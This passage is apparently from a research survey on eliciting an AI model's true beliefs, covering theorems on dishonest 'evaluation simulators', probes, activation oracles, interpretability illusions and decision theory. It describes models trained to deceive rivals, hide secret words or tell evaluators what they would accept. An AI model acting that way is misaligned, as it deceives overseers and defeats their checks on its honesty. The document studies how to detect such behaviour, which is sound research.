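where Pr_A is the probability in the agent's own model of the world. A referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken signal gives an honest answer that is false. This definition ignores confidence, because an agent that is 51% sure the code is correct and one that is 99% sure both honestly answer "correct". Even a perfectly honest agent would therefore reveal which answer it favours but not its credence.

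Friedl and colleagues also prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. So rewarding true answers can encourage honesty, at least on questions where the evaluator knows the truth. Their next two theorems cover evaluators who can be wrong.

**Theorem 5.1.** Suppose the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. Then every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator.

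An evaluator's mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the agent thinks a piece of code is 90% likely to be faulty, but that the engineer evaluating it is 80% likely to pass it. The honest answer, "faulty", earns an expected reward of 0.2, while "correct" earns 0.8. Random slips don't favor the dishonest answer in this way. If the engineer mislabels 5% of the code unpredictably, an agent that is certain a piece of code is faulty earns 0.95 on average by saying so.

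**Theorem 5.2.** Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If a training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares a goal that rewards the agent for giving its best guess about Y with one that rewards it for matching E. If the engineer is right about all the training code, both goals favour the same answers in training, so an agent that always tries to match the engineer performs as well there as an honest one. On adversarial code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, the matching agent answers "correct" and the honest agent answers "faulty". A training strategy that could produce any agent with the best training performance could therefore produce either one.

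The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty but gives no probability of failure, so it would still apply to a strategy that produced honest agents 99.9% of the time.

### What the theorems assume

Theorem 5.2 relies mainly on an assumption of indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if it might output either "for all the developers know". If we assume that a strategy might output any agent that performs optimally in training, it follows almost immediately that it might output a bad one. The substantial step is showing that the evaluation simulator is one of these optimal agents even when every label is correct.

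Gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a network's weights, reaches some solutions more readily than others, so real training is not indifferent in the ordinary sense. If it reliably favoured honest agents and developers knew this, the theorem wouldn't apply. An inductive bias of this kind could solve the problem, as one could for Locatello and colleagues' theorem about unlabelled data. But developers would need evidence that the bias favours honesty on questions they can't check, and good performance on checkable questions isn't enough to show that.

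The impossibility result also concerns strategies that depend only on the agent's behaviour. Two agents can give identical answers in training but have different activations, so feedback based on activations could distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues' penalties use activations in this way, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a source of feedback. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but the feedback would need a readout that follows the agent's belief where the evaluator is wrong. If the readout followed the evaluator's opinion, training on it would reward the simulator.

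Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. These assumptions make the impossibility result more striking, because it holds even when both sides mean the same thing by "correct". They also limit the definition of honesty. If a network's model of the world has no variable for the diamond, the model contains no probability that the network could honestly report.

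Theorem 5.1 also requires that the agent's answer affect nothing except its reward. An assistant might not meet this condition if people act on its advice.

### Which generalisation do models learn?

The counterexamples and theorems don't establish how often real training produces a simulator, so that has to be tested by experiment. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test. The researchers built 12 datasets and fine-tuned models to make systematic errors when a prompt mentioned Bob and to answer correctly when it mentioned Alice. (Alice was the unreliable character in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.) They then fitted probes to the activations in one setting and tested them in another.

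| Probe fitted to | Tested on | Share of the gap recovered by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's questions | Bob's questions | 89% |
| Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | 75% |

The gap is the difference in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful settings. For example, if the model's own answers had an AUROC of 0.95 with Alice and 0.45 with Bob, recovering 89% of the gap would mean an AUROC of about 0.90 on Bob's questions. The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs. A separate method for finding unusual activations detected untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

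With Alice, the correct answer and the model's answer usually agree, but when the two differed, the probes mostly followed the correct answer. Jayabahu's later probes on a Gemma model trained to deceive rivals followed the model's answer instead, so the 2023 result doesn't hold for every model. That result could also be explained by fine-tuning, which taught the models that Alice answers correctly. A probe that tracks what Alice would say would then score as well as one that tracks what the model believes. The test rules out a probe that only reads the model's next answer, but it can't distinguish the model's belief from Alice's.

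Mallen and colleagues fitted probes to models that had already learned to answer in two ways. Testing whether feedback produces simulators requires training a model with a fallible evaluator and seeing what it does elsewhere. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite earlier work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The strong models corrected some of the weaker models' errors but not all. A perfect simulator of the weaker model would have copied every predictable error, so training evidently has some bias away from pure simulation. Theorem 5.1 implies that this correction depends on the strong model not fitting the weaker model's learnable mistakes perfectly.

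Harris and colleagues' own method adds a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training prompts. In one experiment, the task for Qwen2.5-7B was to classify a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem as right or wrong. The evaluator's suggestibility s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the rewards, before minor adjustments, were as follows.

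| User's answer | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

When s is above 1, accepting a wrong answer earns a higher reward than rejecting it. For the test, the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility.

| Training | Rate of wrongly accepting answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
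| Descriptions assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The last row averages nine runs that differed only in their random seed. Six learned to follow the description, while three still agreed with the user about as readily as the original model did, so the standard deviation of the accuracy was 19.3 percentage points. The same data and rewards therefore led to very different behaviour. But the three poor runs may have failed to learn the task, whereas the theorem concerns agents that perform equally well in training.

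The comparison with ordinary training is also weaker evidence than it looks. If s is spread evenly over its range, it averages 1. A model that can't see s then gets the same average reward for accepting wrong answers as for rejecting them, so training gave it no reward for improving.

A second experiment trained a model on political articles with a known slant. Describing the slant during training raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. The original model, before training on these articles, scored 82.0%, so the method undid only part of the damage from the biased data. Harris and colleagues treat these numbers as only indicative because they used one Claude model to write the training articles and a related one to grade the responses.

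This approach uses evaluation simulation. It trains the model to answer as a described evaluator would judge, then gives it a description of an ideal evaluator. For one-digit sums, an ideal evaluator and a model that can add will agree. On a question nobody can answer, the model might instead give the answer people would expect from an ideal evaluator, and these experiments don't test for that.

### Training a model to describe activations

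A reporter can also be a separate language model that reads another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such reporters on about a million examples from tasks with known answers. Some examples were questions about the instructions the target model had received. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as "Is this statement true?" In the rest, the reporter had to predict the words before or after the text that produced the activations.

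To pass an activation v to the oracle, the researchers add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder word:

h′ = h + |h| v/|v|.

Dividing by |v| puts activations from different sources on the same scale. It also gives the oracle the same input for v and 2v, so if a model encoded its confidence in a vector's length, this step would remove that information.

The hardest tests required information that appeared nowhere in the input. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models of this kind, with a different oracle prompt for each type of secret. Their oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It also identified 59% of the hidden instructions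 that another model had received in encoded form, compared with 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did at least as well as the best method that used only prompts and outputs.

The oracle was not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, and the target's prompts didn't contain the secret word. So when the oracle reliably outputs the word, the information must come from the target's activations. This is good evidence that an oracle can sometimes generalise beyond its training questions, although it failed to output the secret word about four times out of five.

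For ordinary facts, the oracle could also succeed by reconstructing the text that the target was reading and then answering from its own knowledge. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with earlier methods for describing activations. On questions such as what currency a country has, it compared descriptions based on activations with answers from a model that saw only the text and the question. The table shows average accuracy on six types of fact.

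| Model | Trained describer | Untrained describer | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, access to the activations gave no advantage. Li and colleagues then trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations. Given the text reconstructed from a whole layer, a model could answer the questions about as accurately as the trained describer. These results show that a describer can do well on such tests without learning anything about the target beyond its input. They don't show whether the describers also pick up something else.

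Li and colleagues addressed that with a controlled task in which the describer's knowledge and the target's could differ. The descriptions often reflected the describer's knowledge instead of the target's. Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word results show that this isn't always so, but the oracle in those tests had no knowledge of its own to draw on. If we ask an oracle whether its target believes that a river froze, the oracle may well have its own belief about the river, and its answer could reflect that instead.

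The training labels make this worse, because the correct label for "Is this statement true?" is the truth even when the target model is wrong. Training therefore penalizes an oracle for reporting the target's false belief, and can reward it for recovering the statement and judging it independently. When the oracle starts as a copy of the target, as in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, the two will usually make the same judgement, so their agreement is weak evidence that the oracle is reporting the target's belief rather than its own. A better test uses facts that researchers have fine-tuned into the target but not the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles can recover some of these.

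*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the target model to report on it, instead of using a separate model. The paper cites earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models do. The persona has access to the target's knowledge, which removes the risk that a separate model would report its own knowledge instead. But the persona could still learn to say what its trainers would accept, and on the questions they can check, that may be indistinguishable from reporting what the model believes.

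## What can interventions on the network add?

A reporter that tells people what they would accept and one that describes the model's beliefs can give the same answer to every question people can check. They may still respond differently when a researcher changes a hidden variable in the process that produces the data, an activation while the network is running, or what the model learns in training. The strongest theorems are about changes to hidden variables, while most experiments on language models change activations.

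### Changing the variables behind the data

Causal representation learning studies hidden variables that may influence one another and that we observe only through a mixing function, x = g(z). It uses several datasets that share the same g, each with an intervention on a hidden variable. A soft intervention changes how the variable depends on its causes. A perfect intervention removes that dependence but lets the variable vary, and a do-intervention fixes it at a single value.

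Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example that shows why it matters which variable changes. Let z₂ and ε be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

z₁ = −z₂ + ε, x₁ = −2z₁ + 2z₂ and x₂ = 2z₁ − z₂.

Substituting for z₁ gives x₁ = −2ε + 4z₂ and x₂ = 2ε − 3z₂. The data could therefore come from two independent hidden variables, ε and z₂, instead of z₁ and z₂. Reducing the variance of z₂ to ¼ doesn't distinguish these accounts, because both predict the same new data.

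Suppose an experiment replaces z₁ with fresh noise of variance 1, independent of z₂. The variance of x₁ becomes 8, and its covariance with x₂ becomes −6. The second account can't produce both values. Replacing ε would leave the term 4z₂ in place, so the variance of x₁ would be at least 16. Replacing z₂ gives a variance of 8 only if the new z₂ has variance ¼, but the covariance is then −7.

Squires and colleagues prove that this works in general for linear models. Once a convention fixes the scale of the hidden variables, ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each variable determine everything except part of the variables' order. In the worst case, leaving out the intervention on even one variable leaves different models indistinguishable.

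*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a single do-intervention can identify one variable, even when the mixing is nonlinear.

**Theorem.** Let g be a polynomial that generates data from hidden variables, and whose coefficients satisfy a condition that makes it invertible. Suppose we have ordinary data and a second dataset in which one hidden variable zᵢ stays fixed while the others vary in every direction. Suppose also that an encoder and a polynomial decoder of the same degree as g together reconstruct all the data, and that the encoder's outputs vary in every direction. If one output ẑₖ is constant on the second dataset, then ẑₖ = ezᵢ + b for some constants e and b.

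The first step of the proof shows that the encoder's outputs are linear functions of the hidden variables, plus constants. With a single hidden variable z and polynomials of degree 2, reconstruction requires both ẑ and ẑ² to be polynomials in z of degree at most 2. If ẑ contained z², then ẑ² would contain z⁴, so ẑ must be linear in z. With several variables, this means that

ẑₖ = a·(the other variables) + ezᵢ + b.

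On the second dataset, ẑₖ and zᵢ are both constant, so the first term must be constant too. Since the other variables vary in every direction, the first term can be constant only if a = 0.

The theorem doesn't require independent variables, so the model's belief and the user's can be correlated. The researcher doesn't need to know which variable was fixed, or at what value. Ahuja and colleagues also allow the second dataset to be selected from the first, as long as zᵢ has the same value throughout the selected data.

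This suggests a way to apply the theorem to beliefs. A competent model should be 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads, so a researcher could collect prompts about coin tosses and vary the user's stated opinion. A readout of the model's belief would stay constant across these prompts, unlike a readout of the user's opinion. But a well-informed observer's belief would also stay constant, so the other variables don't vary in every direction, as the theorem requires. Any combination of the model's belief and the observer's could therefore pass the test.

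*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) allows any smooth, invertible mixing function but requires more data.

| Work | Mixing function | Interventions | What they identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | One perfect intervention per variable | All variables, up to order |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | One do-intervention on a variable | That variable, up to shift and scale |
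| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Smooth and invertible | Two different perfect interventions per variable | All variables, up to order and smooth rescaling |

With only two hidden variables, one perfect intervention on each is enough for von Kügelgen and colleagues' result, as long as the original and changed distributions don't match in a finely tuned way. Soft interventions are not enough in general, because they could change only a variable's noise and leave its dependence on its causes intact. A model in which the noise terms were the real variables would then fit just as well.

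Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that further interventions can't remove the remaining ambiguity. For every intervention on the true variables, there is an equally simple one on the reordered and rescaled variables that produces the same data. So even an ideal set of experiments wouldn't determine the variables' names or signs, as in independent component analysis. However, the strength of each variable's influence on the others is the same in all the equivalent solutions. A researcher could therefore name a variable by its causal role, if only one variable has the role a belief should have.

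Identifying hidden variables doesn't guarantee a valid causal model without additional assumptions. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example in which Squires and colleagues' theorem identifies the variables, but the resulting causal model doesn't correctly represent the interventions used to find it.

### Why editing an activation is different

A researcher can set any activation in a network to any value, but this may not provide all the interventions these theorems need. A belief may be spread over many activations, each of which may also carry other information.

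Suppose two activations hold the model's belief b and the user's opinion u in the form

h₁ = b + u and h₂ = b − u.

Later layers can recover the belief as (h₁ + h₂)/2 and the opinion as (h₁ − h₂)/2. If the researcher sets h₁ to 0, the first formula gives (b − u)/2 and the second gives (u − b)/2, so the edit changes both. To change only the belief, the researcher must add the same amount to h₁ and h₂. Knowing that this is the right edit amounts to knowing which direction represents the belief.

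Ahuja and colleagues' theorem doesn't help find that direction. Holding h₁ + h₂ constant is a do-intervention on the belief, and holding h₁ − h₂ constant is a do-intervention on the user's opinion. Applying the theorem to the edited activations would only recover whichever combination the researcher had chosen to hold constant.

Changing the text avoids this circularity. A new weather report in the prompt can change the model's belief about a frozen river without anyone knowing where the network stores that belief. But the report would also change what any other informed reader would believe, so it isn't an intervention on the model's belief alone.

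### Steering, ablation and swapping

Edits to activations are still useful for testing a candidate that a probe has already found. Let w be the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let h be the activations at some layer. There are three common edits:

- Steering adds a multiple of the direction: h′ = h + αw.
- Ablation removes the component along the direction: h′ = h − (w·h)w.
- Swapping, usually called activation patching, runs the network on a second text with activations h* and copies the component from there: h′ = h + (w·h* − w·h)w.

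After the edit, the remaining layers run as usual, and the researcher compares the new output with the original. Unlike probing alone, this comparison can help distinguish a copy of a fact that later layers use from one they don't. If later layers use the copy that the probe detects, at least some of these edits should change the output, whereas none should if no later layer uses it.

Edits can also help determine what a readout represents. In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, for example, the network is instructed to answer allies truthfully and rivals falsely. Probing on ally trials can't separate the bit from the prescribed answer, because the two are the same. But if the network follows these instructions perfectly, editing different internal variables should have different effects.

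| Variable set to 1 | Answer to an ally | Answer to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| The secret bit | 1 | 0 |
| The prescribed answer | 1 | 1 |
| An unused copy of the bit | 0 | 1 |

The three variables produce three different patterns, so an experiment could distinguish them. But it couldn't establish that the variable in the second row is the model's own belief about the bit. If the network first computed what a knowledgeable observer would think, and then computed its answers from that, editing its representation of the observer's view would have the same effect.

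### Separating a probe's score from the next token

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used edits to compare what drives a probe with what drives the model's output. Circuit tracing usually starts from the token the model is about to produce and works backwards to the internal features that made it likely. They also traced backwards from a probe's score, using transcoders. Like sparse autoencoders, transcoders use a small number of active features, but they reproduce the output of part of a layer's computation.

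For each prompt, Palit and colleagues built one graph of the features behind the probe's score and another of the features behind the next token. They then removed either the features that appeared in only one graph or those that appeared in both. The table shows how the probe's score changed and, in brackets, how often the most likely next token changed.

| Model and probe | Original score | Probe's features removed | Token's features removed | Shared features removed |
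|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.52 | −61.24 (0%) | −0.70 (100%) | −66.02 (38%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.87 | −12.03 (25%) | −0.03 (100%) | −38.94 (67%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.53 (0%) | about 0 (100%) | +0.24 (78%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | about 0 (0%) | −0.02 (100%) | −0.03 (17%) |

Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" use separate circuits. The toxicity results support this fairly well, since removing the probe's own features lowered its score considerably and never changed the next token. The truthfulness results are weaker evidence. In Gemma, removing the probe's own features lowered the score by 29% and changed the next token in a quarter of cases, while removing the shared features lowered the score by 93%. In Llama, removing the probe's own features did not change the score.

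How the researchers selected features also explains some of the separation. They chose features that belonged to one graph but not the other, so we would expect removing them to affect mainly one of the two outcomes. The next token is also a poor test of whether the model uses a belief. After a simple statement such as "The capital of France is Berlin", the most likely token may be a full stop whether or not the model accepts the statement.

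If some of a truth probe's features have no effect on anything the model does, they may not be part of a belief. The probe could be reading information that the model computes but doesn't use. Palit and colleagues also describe one feature that lowered the truthfulness score and responded strongly to names of cities and countries, and another that raised the score and responded to factual claims in the style of news reports. These features may be useful on this dataset because of what its sentences are about, rather than because they represent whether a sentence is true.

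### Testing a whole algorithm

A researcher can also propose a whole algorithm, rather than a single direction, and test whether the network carries it out. In the theory of causal abstraction, an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. An algorithm for the secret-bit game might store the bit and the listener's role and combine them to get the answer. Suppose one text has the bit 0 and an ally, and another has the bit 1 and a rival. If we copy the bit from the second text into the first, the algorithm's answer to the ally becomes 1. The researcher then copies the activations that supposedly represent the bit from the second text into the first and checks whether the network's answer also becomes 1. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions in which the network's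 answer matches the algorithm's.

This test is much stricter than asking whether a probe can read the bit. But Méloux, Portet and colleagues found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that it doesn't single out one explanation even in tiny networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output.

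They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each had 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

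This ambiguity comes partly from the choice of threshold between "off" and "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "or", but if we set the threshold at 1.5, it computes "and". Both interpretations match the activations perfectly, and the network itself contains no threshold.

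Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more explanations. When they increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

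These networks are very different from language models, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem in their experiments. They also question whether it is right to reject a quite different explanation just because it involves one more neuron.

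### When the map can do the work

Testing whether a network implements an algorithm requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, then under fairly weak assumptions one can map any network to any algorithm that computes the same outputs.

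Two of the assumptions help explain why. The first is that different inputs produce different activations, so a flexible enough map can work out the input from the activations and calculate the algorithm's variables from it. The second is that each layer has some activations that lead to each possible output, so after a swap the map can choose activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The map does the computing, so the network does not have to implement the algorithm.

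Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They tested Pythia language models on sentences that require the model to name the person who receives something. With nonlinear maps, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. So a proposed belief variable could pass the same test in a network that has learned nothing.

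Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this, but a linear map will miss any beliefs that the model represents non-linearly. A more flexible map might find those beliefs, but it might also construct beliefs the model doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and argue that there is no principled way to choose how complex the map should be. However, they found that the complexity needed for perfect accuracy fell as training progressed. Comparing a trained network with its untrained version may therefore be more informative than high accuracy on the trained network alone.

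### Edits that activate a dormant pathway

Even a linear edit can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that changing activations along a chosen direction can affect the output through a pathway that is inactive when the network runs normally.

Three activations are enough to see how this happens. Given an input x, let

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, with output y = 2h₂ + h₃.

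The network normally outputs x using only h₃. It never uses h₁, and h₂ is always 0. A probe along the direction w = (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives x/√2, so it recovers the input exactly.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and swap in the component along w from a run with x = 5. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the network's normal output for x = 5. The direction has passed both the probing test and the swapping test, although the network doesn't use it to compute its normal output. The swap works because it uses information from h₁ to push h₂ to a value it never otherwise has, which changes the output. Swapping either h₁ or h₂ alone would leave the output at 1.

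A supposed belief direction could combine an unused record of whether a statement is true with a normally inactive direction that makes the model say "yes". The readout would be accurate, and intervening on the combined direction would change the model's answers. But if the unused record differed from the information the model relies on, the readout would match the unused record.

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the illusion in two realistic settings. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu and colleagues defended the method that searches for such directions. One of their arguments, according to Méloux and colleagues, was that the method's explanations still let people predict and control what the network does. This is a reasonable defence if control is the goal, since the edit in the example does produce the output for x = 5. It is less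 helpful for finding beliefs, because a belief readout needs to track what the model relies on when nobody is editing it.

To reduce the risk, Makelov and colleagues recommend making such edits in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses groups of directions that share as little information as possible, rather than those whose edits have the largest effect. Choosing directions this way would exclude the one in the example, because the input can also be read from h₃, which is at right angles to it.

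### Redundancy and random networks

An edit can also have too little effect. Suppose two parts of a network each detect that a river froze, and the model outputs "yes" if at least one of them is active. Removing only one part leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who tests them one at a time might conclude that the model uses neither. The answer would also have two equally good explanations, one for each part.

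*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that each of several mechanisms is enough to produce the same behaviour. It distinguishes this from underspecification, where the data don't determine which of several explanations is right. The many probes that fit the ally trials are a case of underspecification. Underspecification mainly affects methods that predict a property from activations, while overdetermination mainly affects methods that edit a network and observe the result.

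Allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for example by using only simple probes, reduces underspecification. Dealing with overdetermination requires more informative interventions, such as removing both river detectors together. Swaps are usually more informative than removals because they test whether the network needs a component and also whether that component carries a particular value. But Méloux and colleagues found that several incompatible explanations can still pass every swap. Preferring simpler explanations may not help either, because two minimal explanations can be mirror images of each other, and any rule that treats both sides alike will rate them equally.

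*Dead Salmons* also recommends comparing every result with what the same method finds in a network with random weights. If a truth probe is 80% accurate, the researcher would build, say, 20 networks with the same architecture and random weights, and fit the same kind of probe to each. If all 20 probes are less accurate, the p-value is 1/(20 + 1), or about 0.048. For probing, this comparison removes some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects considerably smaller.

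Randomising one part of the network shows whether the result depends on what that part learned. Repeating the experiment on a partly trained network shows whether the result appears only late in training.

These comparisons can show that a result depends on training, but not that it reflects a belief. A readout of the user's opinion, the model's next answer or common opinion could also work far better in a trained network than in a random one.

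### Teaching the model a fact

A researcher can also try to change a belief through training, which doesn't require knowing where the network stores it. One way is to generate many documents that treat a false claim as true and then fine-tune the model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) studies how deeply models hold facts implanted in this and other ways. It tests whether a model applies the fact in related contexts, such as rough numerical estimates several logical steps away, and whether the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own answer or someone challenges it. It also uses linear probes to test whether the fact's representation resembles that of genuine knowledge.

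Prompting and targeted edits to the network's internals did not implant facts deeply. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents often did, and the implanted facts behaved much like genuine knowledge. But implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were fragile, and the model represented them differently from genuine knowledge.

Implanting facts can create a case that truth labels can't provide, in which the model's belief differs from the truth and the researcher has an independent reason to expect the difference. Suppose a river did not freeze in 1951. The researcher trains one copy of a model on documents saying that the river froze and another on documents saying that it didn't. Both copies receive the same prompt, in which the user says that the river froze. If the training works, the possible readouts should give these results.

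| What the readout tracks | Copy taught that it froze | Copy taught that it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | no | no |
| The user's opinion | yes | yes |
| The model's belief | yes | no |
| The model's frank answer | yes | no |
| What the model thinks experts would say | yes | no |

This design separates the model's belief from the truth and from the user's opinion, but not from the last two rows, the model's answer and what it thinks people believe. Instructing both copies to lie would separate the belief from the answer. Separating it from what the model thinks people believe is harder, because documents that teach the model a fact also teach it that people write about that fact as true. The researcher could train a third copy on documents that describe the freeze as a popular misconception. A readout of common opinion should then return "yes" and a readout of the model's belief "no".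 But the belief would still match what experts would say.

Like the interventions in the identification theorems, this training changes a hidden variable without the researcher first knowing its direction. But the theorems assume a fixed mixing function, whereas fine-tuning changes the network's weights. A readout fitted to one copy may therefore fail on another because the two copies represent their beliefs differently. Fine-tuning may also change several variables at once, as in the last three rows of the table.

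The training history also shows only which claims were in the documents, not whether the model came to believe them. To check whether the training worked, Slocum and colleagues used behavioural tests and probes. If probes are part of the evidence that a model believes an implanted fact, a researcher can't use that fact as an independent test of the same probes. Behavioural tests avoid this circularity, but they depend on assumptions about how a model acts on its beliefs.

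## Can beliefs be recovered from what a system does with them?

Testing for a belief by watching what a system does requires assumptions about how beliefs lead to actions, and decision theorists have worked out which assumptions are enough. The main difficulty is that an action depends on what an agent wants as well as what it believes. A system that tells a walker to cross a frozen river may believe the ice will hold and want the walker to be safe, or believe the ice will break and want the walker to drown.

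### Measuring belief with bets

Frank Ramsey proposed a way to measure credences from choices in his essay *Truth and Probability*. It begins with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about in itself, such as whether a coin lands heads, which Ramsey called ethically neutral. Let a and b be the utilities of two outcomes, where a is better. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a gamble that gives a on heads and b on tails and one that gives the reverse. If p is its credence in heads, then

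pa + (1 − p)b = pb + (1 − p)a, so (2p − 1)(a − b) = 0.

Since a and b differ, p must be 0.5, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* explains.

The observer can then use the coin to set a scale for utility, with the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. An outcome that the agent likes exactly as much as a coin toss between those two has a utility of 0.5, and further tosses fill in the rest of the scale. To measure the agent's credence in some other proposition q, the observer offers a gamble worth 1 if q is true and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of this gamble is P(q), so if the agent likes it exactly as much as an outcome with a utility of 0.7, its credence in q is 70%.

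Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* describes Ramsey's supporting theorem as somewhat incomplete. Leonard Savage gave a complete theorem in 1954. His agent ranks acts, each of which has a consequence in every possible state of the world. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) summarizes the theorem, the ranking satisfies seven postulates exactly when there is a unique probability measure P and a bounded utility function U such that the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility. The agent behaves as if it had P and U, but it doesn't need to be aware of either.

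Savage derives an agent's probabilities from its choices between bets with the same prize. If an agent would rather win £10 when it rains than when a certain horse wins, Savage infers that the agent thinks rain is more likely. As *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015) describes, he then divides the possible states into many events that the agent considers equally likely. If there are 1,000 of these events and it takes at least 300 to cover rain, the agent's probability for rain is about 0.3.

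### The same bets from different beliefs

The inference from the two £10 bets assumes that £10 is worth the same to the agent when it rains as when the horse wins. Economists call this assumption state-independent utility. Without this assumption, Savage's probability is no longer unique.

Suppose an agent chooses among bets that pay x if it rains and y if it stays dry, with x and y already measured in utility. The agent may also value the same prize more in one kind of weather than in the other, so each state has a weight.

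| | Credence in rain | Weight if rain | Credence in dry | Weight if dry | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5x + 0.5y |
| Second agent | 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5x + 0.5y |

The two agents give every bet the same value, so they rank all bets identically. One thinks rain is as likely as not, while the other thinks it is unlikely but cares more about prizes when it happens. Any credence p in rain strictly between 0 and 1 would give the same values if prizes were weighted by 0.5/p when it rains and 0.5/(1 − p) when it doesn't, so the bets rule out only certainty about whether it will rain.

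Watching the agents learn doesn't help distinguish their beliefs. Suppose both hear a forecast that is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. By Bayes' rule, the first agent's credence in rain rises to 0.75 and the second's to 0.5. The first now values bets at 0.75x + 0.25y and the second at x + ⅓y. The second's value for every bet is 4/3 of the first's, so both agents still rank bets the same way.

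Savage's postulates don't exclude the second agent. They guarantee that some state-independent utility function fits the agent's preferences. But *The shape of incomplete preferences* points out that the agent's true utilities could still depend on the state, in which case Savage's probabilities would not be its degrees of belief. *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016) credits Jacques Drèze and Robert Aumann with fully setting out the problem. Savage told Aumann that it was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along."

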